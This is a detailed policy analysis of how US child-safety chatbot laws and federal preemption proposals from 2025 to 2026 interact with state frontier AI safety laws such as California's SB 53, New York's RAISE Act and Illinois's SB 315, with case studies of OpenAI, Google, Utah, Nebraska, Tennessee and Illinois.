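Common Sense Media gave up a ban on student smartphones in schools and a ban on minors' use of chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. The second ban could have been expensive for OpenAI. *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced plans to allow erotica for verified adults. Because the ban was based on what a chatbot was capable of, it might have applied to ChatGPT even if minors couldn't reach that material.

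OpenAI gave up more, accepting audits and yearly risk assessments after a first proposal that added almost nothing to existing law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED that trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate", which fits the explanation that companies support these bills to protect their reputations. Some advocates suspected that OpenAI instead feared California would follow Australia and ban children from its products, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

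### What critics said about the merged measure

In a February letter to legislators, Common Cause's *Concerns Parents and Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), eight people from child safety and technology policy groups objected that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly. The term covered significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, but not mental or emotional distress, even severe depression. A company would have had to alert a linked parent only if its system determined that the child "will" suffer such harm, and could have withheld the alert if it reasonably believed that telling the parent would be against the child's interests.

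The critics also objected to the limits on lawsuits. Only the attorney general could have enforced the measure, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation or $10,000 for a willful one. Families could not have sued under it, and it appeared to bar class actions under any law over AI harm to children. A family like the Raines could apparently still have brought its own negligence case. But Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns* describes a later letter warning that the measure's treatment of encrypted content might make it harder for families to get a dead child's chat logs as evidence. These provisions support the idea that OpenAI was worried about lawsuits.

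A third objection was that the legislature would have needed a two-thirds vote to amend the measure, and could have made only changes that furthered its purposes. John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told KQED that this would make it hard to respond to new dangers, according to the article on LAist's site. But the two-thirds rule was looser than California's default, which bars the legislature from amending a voter-approved statute without going back to the voters unless the statute allows it. SB 1119 also later won far more than two-thirds of the vote in both chambers. The requirement to further the measure's purposes might have been the bigger obstacle, because companies could have challenged any stronger rule in court.

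Some of the letter's other points are weaker. It said that OpenAI would probably escape the measure's privacy rules because OpenAI was a nonprofit. But OpenAI had restructured the previous October, and a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit now ran its business.

None of these provisions would have stopped California from passing another frontier law. If the measure had hindered frontier regulation, it would most likely have done so by affecting how people voted on other measures. CalMatters reported that others had proposed ballot measures to create a state commission that could slow or stop the development of dangerous models. If one of those had appeared on the ballot with a popular child safety measure backed by OpenAI, some voters might have felt that approving the child safety measure was enough. But no available source says that OpenAI planned this, and it had an obvious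 reason to want its own child safety measure because Common Sense Media was already proposing a stricter one.

### From the ballot measure to SB 1119

OpenAI soon stopped pursuing the measure. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, and the AI policy nonprofit Encode AI welcomed the decision on February 12. But OpenAI hadn't formally withdrawn the measure, and in March more than two dozen groups sent a letter asking it to do so. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, argued that a company facing lawsuits from at least seven families shouldn't write the rules that govern it.

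Adam Billen of Encode AI told Decrypt that OpenAI had left $10 million in the campaign's committee as a threat. If legislators passed a bill OpenAI disliked, the company could pay to gather signatures and ask voters to override the legislature. The threat would help OpenAI shape a bill that seemed likely to pass, even if the company never intended to put the measure on the ballot. However, Billen was an opponent describing OpenAI's motives, and OpenAI did not respond to Decrypt.

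The measure still influenced the law. According to the Assembly committee's July analysis, SB 1119 and a parallel bill were intended to build on the measure's framework. The analysis lists no major AI developer among SB 1119's supporters or opponents, although TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 very late. In a letter dated August 28, it told Newsom that it strongly supported the bill, including its audits, age checks and risk assessments (OpenAI, 2026). It published a statement, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), on August 31, the same day the Assembly passed the bill (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026).

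Legislators had also amended the bill on August 28, partly to limit when families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, citing Politico, reports that Altman had tried to speak with Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly, and it isn't clear whether Altman affected the amendments. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's support depended on the final text.

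The letter contains two other clues about what OpenAI wanted. It says OpenAI had already built many of the required protections into ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17 launched ten days earlier. Compliance would therefore cost OpenAI less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. The letter also praises the bill for recognizing that "AI is not social media". SB 1119 let OpenAI keep its teenage users, whereas a law Newsom signed the same day as SB 1119 makes social media companies either drop features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or exclude those users (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

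The idea that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals fits the final bill less well. The bill temporarily exempts smaller companies, so OpenAI will have to pay for audits years before many of its competitors do.

OpenAI opposed AB 1064 in 2025. That December it made a proposal that copied existing law, in January it accepted audits, and it then supported a law that also lets some families sue. It accepted more regulation as the likely alternatives got worse for it. Each of these steps makes sense even if OpenAI wasn't trying to prevent a frontier bill. California had already passed SB 53 before the December proposal, so there was less frontier regulation left to prevent, though OpenAI may still have wanted to avoid stricter rules.

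### Google and the chatbot bills in six states

Google seems to have put more effort into the wording of chatbot bills in other states. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six had much the same structure as Oregon's new chatbot law, but they differed from it in ways that would help companies:

- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excluded some of Google's and Meta's products.
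- The bills limited lawsuits, and the most restrictive ones let only the attorney general enforce the law.
- The bills narrowed the situations in which a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's rules for minors, for example, covered only account holders, so a child who used a chatbot without an account might not have been protected.

Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and a Google representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing on March 18. The similar wording in the six bills suggests that someone coordinated them, but it doesn't prove that Google wrote them. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's role. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, said he hadn't seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" in its work with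 legislators.

Bagchi also defended the narrow definitions of a minor. If a law makes a company responsible for users it should have recognized as children, the company may have to check everyone's age or collect more data about how people behave. Either would reduce users' privacy, but that concern doesn't explain why a chatbot inside a search engine or a social network should be exempt.

Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which wanted a different bill in Hawaii, said such laws would leave legislators feeling that "they did their job" while children remained unprotected. He was describing symbolic legislation. He worried that it would take the place of stronger child safety laws, and his concern applies to frontier laws only if legislators also feel they have finished with AI as a whole.

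The concession calculation suggests that Google probably didn't support these chatbot bills to prevent frontier laws. If a frontier law has a 3% chance of passing in one of these states, then with the costs used earlier, preventing it would be worth only 6 to Google, while the chatbot law would cost 10. Google might still have hoped that a lenient bill would become a national model, but it would have valued exemptions for its own products even if nobody had ever proposed a frontier law.

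Companies do not always control such bills once legislators start amending them. When Colorado's chatbot bill, HB 1263, was new, The Colorado Sun found no organization registered to lobby against it. In May, senators added a requirement that chatbots shut down sexually explicit conversations, according to the Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026). But they rejected another amendment on the "technically feasible" standard, which requires companies to introduce only the protections they can feasibly build. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana Peralta died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, asked the governor to veto the bill because of that standard. She believed technology companies had shaped the bill behind the scenes.

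### Developers' positions side by side

Some AI companies have supported narrow bills and opposed frontier bills, as one would expect if they used narrow bills mainly to avoid frontier regulation. Others haven't, and several changed their positions when the bills changed.

| Company | Narrow bills | Frontier bills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Opposed AB 1064 in 2025; supported SB 1119 in 2026 | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024; welcomed the weakened RAISE Act in December 2025 |
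| Google | Supported chatbot bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska in 2026 | Objected to SB 1047 |
| Meta | Supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025 | Objected to SB 1047; called SB 53 a positive step |
| Anthropic | Among neither the supporters nor the opponents of SB 1119 listed in July 2026 | Said SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs; endorsed SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 |
| X and xAI | X supported KOSA in 2024 | Elon Musk, who owned both companies, said California should probably pass SB 1047 |

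Google and Meta come closest to the expected pattern, but Meta's approval of SB 53 complicates it. OpenAI has opposed one strict harm-specific bill and one strict frontier bill, and supported a later bill of each kind, so it seems to care at least as much about a bill's strictness as about its subject. SB 1047 split the industry (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Anthropic is the clearest counterexample. It endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it and later endorsed SB 315. A company that wants a frontier law has no reason to support a narrow law that prevents one. The table can't show why Anthropic wants frontier laws. It may fear catastrophe, already do most of what the laws require, or want to burden its rivals. Anthropic also had less to gain or lose from laws about children, because in 2025 its terms required users of the Claude app to be at least 18.

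Musk's support for SB 1047 is weaker evidence. He gave it in a social media post when xAI was a young company trying to catch up with the developers the bill would mostly have affected. A company can also endorse a child safety bill and still fail badly at child safety. X supported KOSA two years before the Grok scandal.

### Political committees

Endorsing a bill costs a company little, but companies and their investors also spend large sums on elections. A Los Angeles Times report carried by Magzter describes technology companies funding political committees to resist state AI policy. The best known committee is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national framework instead of differing state laws. That November, it chose Alex Bores, the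 New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target.

Meta started its own committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, in September 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the industry. Its stated goals are to promote American leadership in AI and to put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. Of the examples here, this is the closest match for the concession argument, because Meta offered voters a narrow protection, which leaves much of the work to parents, while resisting broad state rules.

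In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic said the group would push for transparency from AI developers and for rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The campaign against Bores suggests that opponents of frontier regulation don't rely on child safety laws to reduce the pressure for it. They can spend money to defeat the people who write frontier bills, which may deter other legislators without requiring companies to accept new rules.

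## Child safety as an exemption and a bargaining chip in federal preemption

Congress could pass one bill that protects children from chatbots and preempts state laws on catastrophic risk, so that California could no longer enforce SB 53. This is the most direct way a narrow law could replace a frontier law, because it wouldn't depend on voters losing interest or committees running out of time.

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can preempt state laws. It can set a floor, which lets states add stronger rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. It can also bar states from regulating a subject even if it sets no federal rules of its own. A carve-out exempts some state laws from preemption, and in AI bills it usually covers laws that protect children.

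A carve-out for child safety laws helps supporters of preemption because child safety groups and state attorneys general are among their most effective opponents. Frontier laws lose their strongest allies if these opponents stop fighting once their own laws are exempt, but benefit if the opponents distrust the carve-out and keep fighting.

### The moratorium vote of July 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. Senator Ted Cruz then rewrote the moratorium as a condition of receiving new federal broadband money.

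Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the House version. They wanted to keep state laws including bans on AI-made explicit images and election deepfakes. Seventeen Republican governors also objected in June. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* lists governors, lawmakers, consumer advocates and child safety groups among the opponents, who warned that the moratorium would wipe out state protections before Congress had enacted federal ones.

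At the end of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, but only if those laws didn't put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said companies could use that condition against almost any law. Blackburn withdrew her support a day after making the deal, according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*. She said the text could let technology companies keep exploiting children, and that Congress shouldn't block the states until it had passed laws like KOSA. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

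The vote count overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after the compromise collapsed, and the result might have been close if Blackburn had kept to the deal. Opponents also had concerns besides child safety. Many governors objected to losing state authority, and Blackburn's state, Tennessee, has a music industry and a law against AI imitations of singers' voices.

No state had a frontier law yet. New York's RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. The House version would have made both unenforceable, and Cruz's version would have cost states federal money for enforcing them. People defending deepfake and child safety laws therefore helped keep frontier regulation possible. This may be the best American evidence that narrow laws have helped frontier laws, since a state with a popular AI law to lose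 had an extra reason to oppose the moratorium. But the moratorium failed partly because its carve-out was badly worded, and better wording might have kept Blackburn's support.

### The executive order

Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill, but dropped the effort in December 2025. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some Republicans wanted a compromise that would let states protect children and prevent fraud, while President Trump's opposition to laws like RAISE seemed unlikely to fade. A bill that satisfied both those Republicans and Trump would have blocked state frontier laws while leaving child safety and fraud laws in place.

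Trump's executive order of December 11 follows the same pattern. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so section 8 tells two White House advisers to draft a recommendation that Congress preempt state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Section 8(b) tells them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Laws on catastrophic risk are not on the list.

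The exemption applies only to the recommendation. Section 8(b) doesn't limit the Justice Department task force that the order created to challenge state AI laws in court, or the order's threat to withhold some federal funding. The law firm Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* adds that the order doesn't protect every law with a child safety rationale, citing the White House's opposition to Utah's HB 286 two months later.

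### The package of June 2026

In 2025 Blackburn said Congress should pass KOSA before it blocked state laws. In March 2026 she released a draft bill that included it. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that the draft would also require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users and, after two years, end platforms' legal protection for what their users post. The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, described her draft as setting a floor for child safety and a rival White House framework as setting a ceiling. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies warned there that House leaders would probably try to get broad preemption in exchange for minimal protections for children.

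Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on June 8 that Blackburn and the White House were negotiating a trade. The administration would get preemption of some state AI laws. In return it would support three measures:

- the Senate version of KOSA, which includes a duty of care;
- the NO FAKES Act, on AI replicas of people's voices and likenesses;
- age verification requirements.

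Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, writes that the preemption would last three years, citing Axios. But Axios mentioned three years only when discussing a separate House bill, so the figure is doubtful.

The scope of the preemption matters more than how long it lasts. Blackburn's office called it "subject-matter" preemption, which according to Biometric Update would displace only state AI laws in the areas the federal package covered. Her spokesperson told Axios it was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety".

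Taken literally, this would have spared frontier laws. A package about children, replicas and age checks would displace state laws on the same subjects, so California might have lost parts of its chatbot laws and kept SB 53. Advocates of frontier regulation had feared the opposite trade. But nobody had settled the wording. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported later in June that White House factions disagreed about how broad the preemption should be. If the broader faction had won, or the package had gained a weak section on frontier models, SB 53 could still have been at risk.

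Few people outside the negotiations seemed happy with the deal:

- Child safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws, according to Axios, although KOSA was what many of them had spent years asking for.
- A technology lobbyist in *White House's new push to block state AI* (2026) was surprised by the talks, given the industry's concerns about the bills and the likely lack of support in the House.
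- The James Madison Institute, a think tank that wants relief from state AI rules, called preemption on these terms a "Pyrrhic victory" because the bills would restrict online speech.
- Pro-family groups wanted more, including the GUARD Act on minors and chatbots, according to The Daily Signal's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats*.

The child safety groups' reaction matters most for frontier laws. In theory, they should have accepted preemption in exchange for a federal law they wanted. Their reluctance suggests that they valued the states' freedom to act as well as the protections, which would make them more reliable allies for frontier laws than the theory assumes. However, subject-matter preemption put their own state laws at risk, so a deal that preserved those laws and cancelled only frontier laws would have been a much better test of their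 loyalty.

The House then weakened the deal by passing its KIDS Act on June 29 without a duty of care. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). The Congressional Record shows that House leaders brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority. It passed 267 to 117, only 11 votes more than it needed, so adding a contested preemption clause could easily have defeated it. The bill already had its own preemption dispute, and Thayer argued in *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) that this dispute was the real issue in the fight over the House package.

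The parts of the June package then moved separately. Cruz's committee approved KOSA in August, and Cruz blocked the NO FAKES Act on the Senate floor on September 30. Raw Story describes that clash as part of his long-running rift with Blackburn over AI regulation, and IAPP traces much of the bad feeling to the moratorium deal she abandoned. Congress had enacted neither bill by September 30, so Blackburn had not gotten what the administration had offered in exchange for preemption.

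### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a different exchange in a draft bill that would replace state frontier laws with a federal one. Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026) would stop states from establishing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

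The draft uses deployment as the dividing line for preemption. Development means what a developer does before making a model available, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens on or after deployment, enforce laws of general application and hear ordinary lawsuits. Lori Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft's text doesn't distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

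Courts might have struggled to apply that line. SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents after release, so California could have argued that this part of the law was not preempted. SB 1119, the state's child safety law, requires companies to assess a chatbot's risks to children before releasing it. A company could have argued that this requirement regulates development, and California could have replied that it regulates the offering of a product. The draft's preemption section has no exemption for laws about children, so SB 1119 would have had to rely on the general exceptions.

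In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire licensed outside auditors, who would also have judged whether the frameworks were good enough. That is more than SB 53 requires. But the auditing section would have expired after three years. Because the first audit could have come as late as a year after enactment, with later ones every six months, each developer might have gone through only four or five audits.

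The draft drew opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that the draft would turn today's state laws from a floor into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but said that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. His complaint shows that child safety concerns could still hurt a preemption bill, even one with real frontier rules. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

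### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 21. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says that section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It would preserve "laws protecting minors", laws of general application, and rules on how people deploy and use AI. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, but all three were already law, so the word "new" is confusing.

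This bill comes closest to sparing narrow state laws while cancelling frontier ones. The exemption addresses Steinhauser's objection about children and leaves chatbot laws like SB 1119 in place. But the bill would replace the states' frontier laws with a federal one that is stronger than California's in several respects. Unlike California's SB 53, it would require the largest developers to have licensed outside verifiers continuously assess their safety measures. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or up to 90 days on a final one, and renew the suspension only on a new finding.

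According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, the bill drops all of the draft's whistleblower protections, although it lets members of the public report incidents confidentially. An employee who reported a danger could lose their job as a result. Whistleblower protection isn't among the three areas closed to states, so California's protections would probably survive.

In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The House had not voted on the bill when members left to campaign. In November, Trahan proposed a revision that would make the federal law a floor by keeping stronger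 state rules in place.

| Proposal | State frontier laws | State child safety laws | New federal frontier duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | AI-specific ones unenforceable for ten years | None |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | Five-year pause as a condition of broadband money | Exempt unless too burdensome for AI | None |
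| White House and Blackburn package, June 2026 | Unclear | Displaced where the package covered the same subject | None among the reported terms |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Displaced for three years where they regulate development | Kept where they apply on or after deployment | Frameworks, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Displaced in three areas | Exempt | Frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders |

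The effect of a carve-out for children depended on what the rest of the bill did. The 2025 proposals would have blocked state frontier laws without putting anything in their place, so the carve-out in the 2025 compromise could have helped pass a ban with no federal rules behind it. The House bills of 2026 would have replaced the state laws with federal ones. In the FRONTIER Act, the carve-out removes one objection to a federal frontier law, so concern about children could end up helping frontier regulation, though it would displace the states' versions.

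### One national rule or the laws on offer

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that protection shouldn't depend on a person's zip code, because developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. They also argued that a single rule would spare companies from following dozens of different laws, and that a law written by both parties might survive a change of government.

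The argument that protection shouldn't depend on zip code works better for chatbot laws than for frontier laws. A company can limit a child's chatbot use to two hours a day in California and set no limit in Texas. But if SB 53 leads a developer to secure its model weights or test for help with weapons, people in Texas benefit just as much. That reach also means California may set the balance between risk and innovation for people who can't vote there, a problem the policy writers Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein have raised. The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons and attackers that states lack.

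The law professor Peter Salib (2025) accepted that a federal law might be better but thought it foolish to wait for one. He wrote *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* two weeks before the moratorium vote, in reply to Ball, Rozenshtein and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. Frazier had objected to RAISE because its penalties might be the wrong size, its terms were vague, the attorney general had limited resources and there might be too few auditors. Salib answered that such objections apply to almost any law. RAISE at least covered only companies that spent over $100 million on training, and it let them choose their own safeguards.

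He also argued that preemption was premature. No state had a law on catastrophic risk yet, so the first one couldn't create a patchwork, and later states might copy it. If bad or conflicting laws appeared, Congress could preempt them then. The Trump administration opposed AI safety rules, so a ten-year moratorium would probably mean years with no law.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose Congress had a 10% chance of passing a frontier law in each year of a ten-year moratorium, and that any such law took effect the following year. The expected number of years without a law is

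1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.5

The country would spend about six and a half of the ten years unprotected. Letting states act first avoids most of that gap and doesn't stop Congress from replacing their laws later. The main drawback is that companies may have to comply with state laws for a few years and then adapt to a federal one.

Salib was largely right to predict that states would copy one another. New York rewrote RAISE to resemble SB 53. He was also right that Congress wouldn't pass a frontier law soon, although he may have underestimated how interested federal politicians would become by 2026.

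His argument is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act than against the moratorium, because the bill would replace the states' frontier rules with its own. The argument would still have some force if the federal rules were legally vulnerable. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it a bold bet to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive review. If a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption clause standing, neither set of rules would apply. Congress could prevent this by specifying that the preemption ends if the duties do. Trahan's November revision would reduce the risk by letting stronger state rules continue.

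### After the November 2026 elections

Congress returned from the elections with little time left and no agreement. The Senate's talks on a frontier bill had stalled, although the bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some catastrophic risks. By early December, Congress had neither preempted state frontier laws nor enacted a federal frontier law to replace them.

The annual defense bill was the most likely way to pass something quickly, because Congress nearly always passes one. Axios reported in June that Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin had filed two measures as amendments to it: the DEFIANCE Act on sexual deepfakes, and the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims sue companies for hosting child sexual abuse material. Neither proposal depended on the White House's preemption deal. An earlier attempt to add preemption to the defense bill failed in 2025.

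Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will die. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, two days earlier. A preemption bill in the new Congress would therefore displace frontier laws that companies already have to follow in California and New York, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have blocked such laws before they took effect.

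## Putting child safety and catastrophic risk in one bill

Some state legislators have tried bundling, which puts rules on present harms and rules on catastrophic risk in the same bill. This is the opposite of a carve-out, which separates child safety laws from frontier laws. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reports such bills in at least four states in 2026: Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. All four bills built on the frontier laws of California and New York and added duties toward children.

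### How Utah's HB 286 would have worked

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The substitute text of January 28, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as California's SB 53 and uses nearly the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

A large frontier developer would have had to publish and follow a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks, much the same as SB 53's safety framework. If it also ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users, it would have needed a child protection plan too, describing how it assessed and limited risks to them.

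The bill lists ten topics for the public safety plan and repeats seven of them in the child protection plan, some almost word for word. The table shows which of the main duties served both purposes.

| Duty | Catastrophic risk | Child safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan covers standards, risk assessment, mitigation, outside evaluators, updates, incident response and internal governance | Yes | Yes |
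| Plan covers security of model weights, internal use of models, and review of risk assessments before release | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments before release | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about the risks | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Alert the authorities within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes | No |
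| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |

Both halves carried the same penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general could seek them. The whistleblower section covered any employee who reasonably believed that something posed a specific and substantial threat to public safety or to a minor. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

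The bill appropriated no money for enforcement. Penalties would have gone into an account that legislators could use to pay for investigations and for experts on frontier models. A fine in a child safety case could therefore have helped pay for a case about biological weapons. No state law now in force links the two subjects as directly.

The child safety half applied only to companies that had trained a frontier model, so a company that built companion chatbots on someone else's model would have had no duties under it, however many children used them. It defined a reportable "child safety incident" as a chatbot doing something that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress. A company would have had to decide that its own chatbot met that standard before it knew it had anything to report.

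### The White House memo and two failed bills

A House committee unanimously supported HB 286, according to *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026). Then, on February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore. The letter, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is a single sentence saying the administration is "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" that goes against its AI agenda. It gives no legal argument and doesn't mention the bill's child safety or catastrophic risk provisions.

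A source told Axios' *Scoop* that White House officials had urged Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. According to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, setting it aside. The session ended on March 6 without a final vote.

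Utah's Republican leaders gave the reasons that the memo had left out. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concern about a state telling the federal government what to do on national security. In Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026), he added that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids". Cullimore objected that it tried to shape a widely applicable technology instead of responding to a specific product. These objections all concern the frontier half of HB 286, so that contested half appears to have caused the popular child-safety half to fail.

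But Fiefia had also sponsored a separate chatbot bill, HB 438, and it failed too. It would have required hourly reminders to minors that they weren't talking to a human, required referrals to crisis services, and banned chatbots from encouraging minors toward suicide or sexual behavior. Schultz said the House would "for sure" move it forward. The House passed it 68 to 1, and Cullimore sponsored it in the Senate. The bill also dealt with child safety, which Trump's executive order had listed as a subject to leave to the states. On March 5 the Senate rejected it 12 to 15, three votes short of a majority of the chamber, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026).

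Separating the children's rules from the frontier rules was therefore not enough to get them through, and HB 286 might have died in the Senate even if the White House had never written. In KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*, Fiefia said he would keep working on HB 286 with industry and others before the next session.

### Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois

Nebraska's bill, LB 1083, fixed one of the gaps in Utah's. It covered large frontier developers and any chatbot provider with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States, even if the provider had not trained a frontier model. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) shows that nobody testified against the bill at its February hearing. Its supporters included the attorney general's office, Mothers Against Media Addiction, two religious advocacy groups and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that works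 on severe AI risks.

The committee then voted 7 to 0 to advance the bill with an amendment that replaced its entire text with language from a different bill. The new text would have required chatbot companies to put users' well-being ahead of profit and barred minors from chatbots with human-like features, but it had no rules on catastrophic risk. The legislature shelved this version on April 17, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Three days earlier, the governor had approved the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which is also a bundle but pairs a chatbot safety act with provisions on farm data privacy rather than catastrophic risk.

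Tennessee's bill got further. Its Senate sponsor, the Republican Ken Yager, told a committee on March 24 that it was "dear to my heart" because it protected children. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the frontier rules, and attributes the change to White House intervention. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reports instead that the amended bill kept duties on catastrophic risk, but defined the term more narrowly and required companies to publish only summaries of their safety practices. The two articles may describe different amendments.

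The House passed its version of the bill 94 to 0 on April 16, as LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) records. But the Senate had sent its version back to committee the day before, and the bill died when the legislature adjourned on April 24. Legislators sent the governor a separate chatbot bill, which had passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 90 to 0, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

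Illinois did the opposite and kept the frontier half. The bundled House bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required a single plan covering both child safety and catastrophic risk. It was also stricter than Utah's bill, because it would have prohibited a large developer from using or releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". Legislators also had a frontier-only bill before them and passed another bill with the same title, SB 315.

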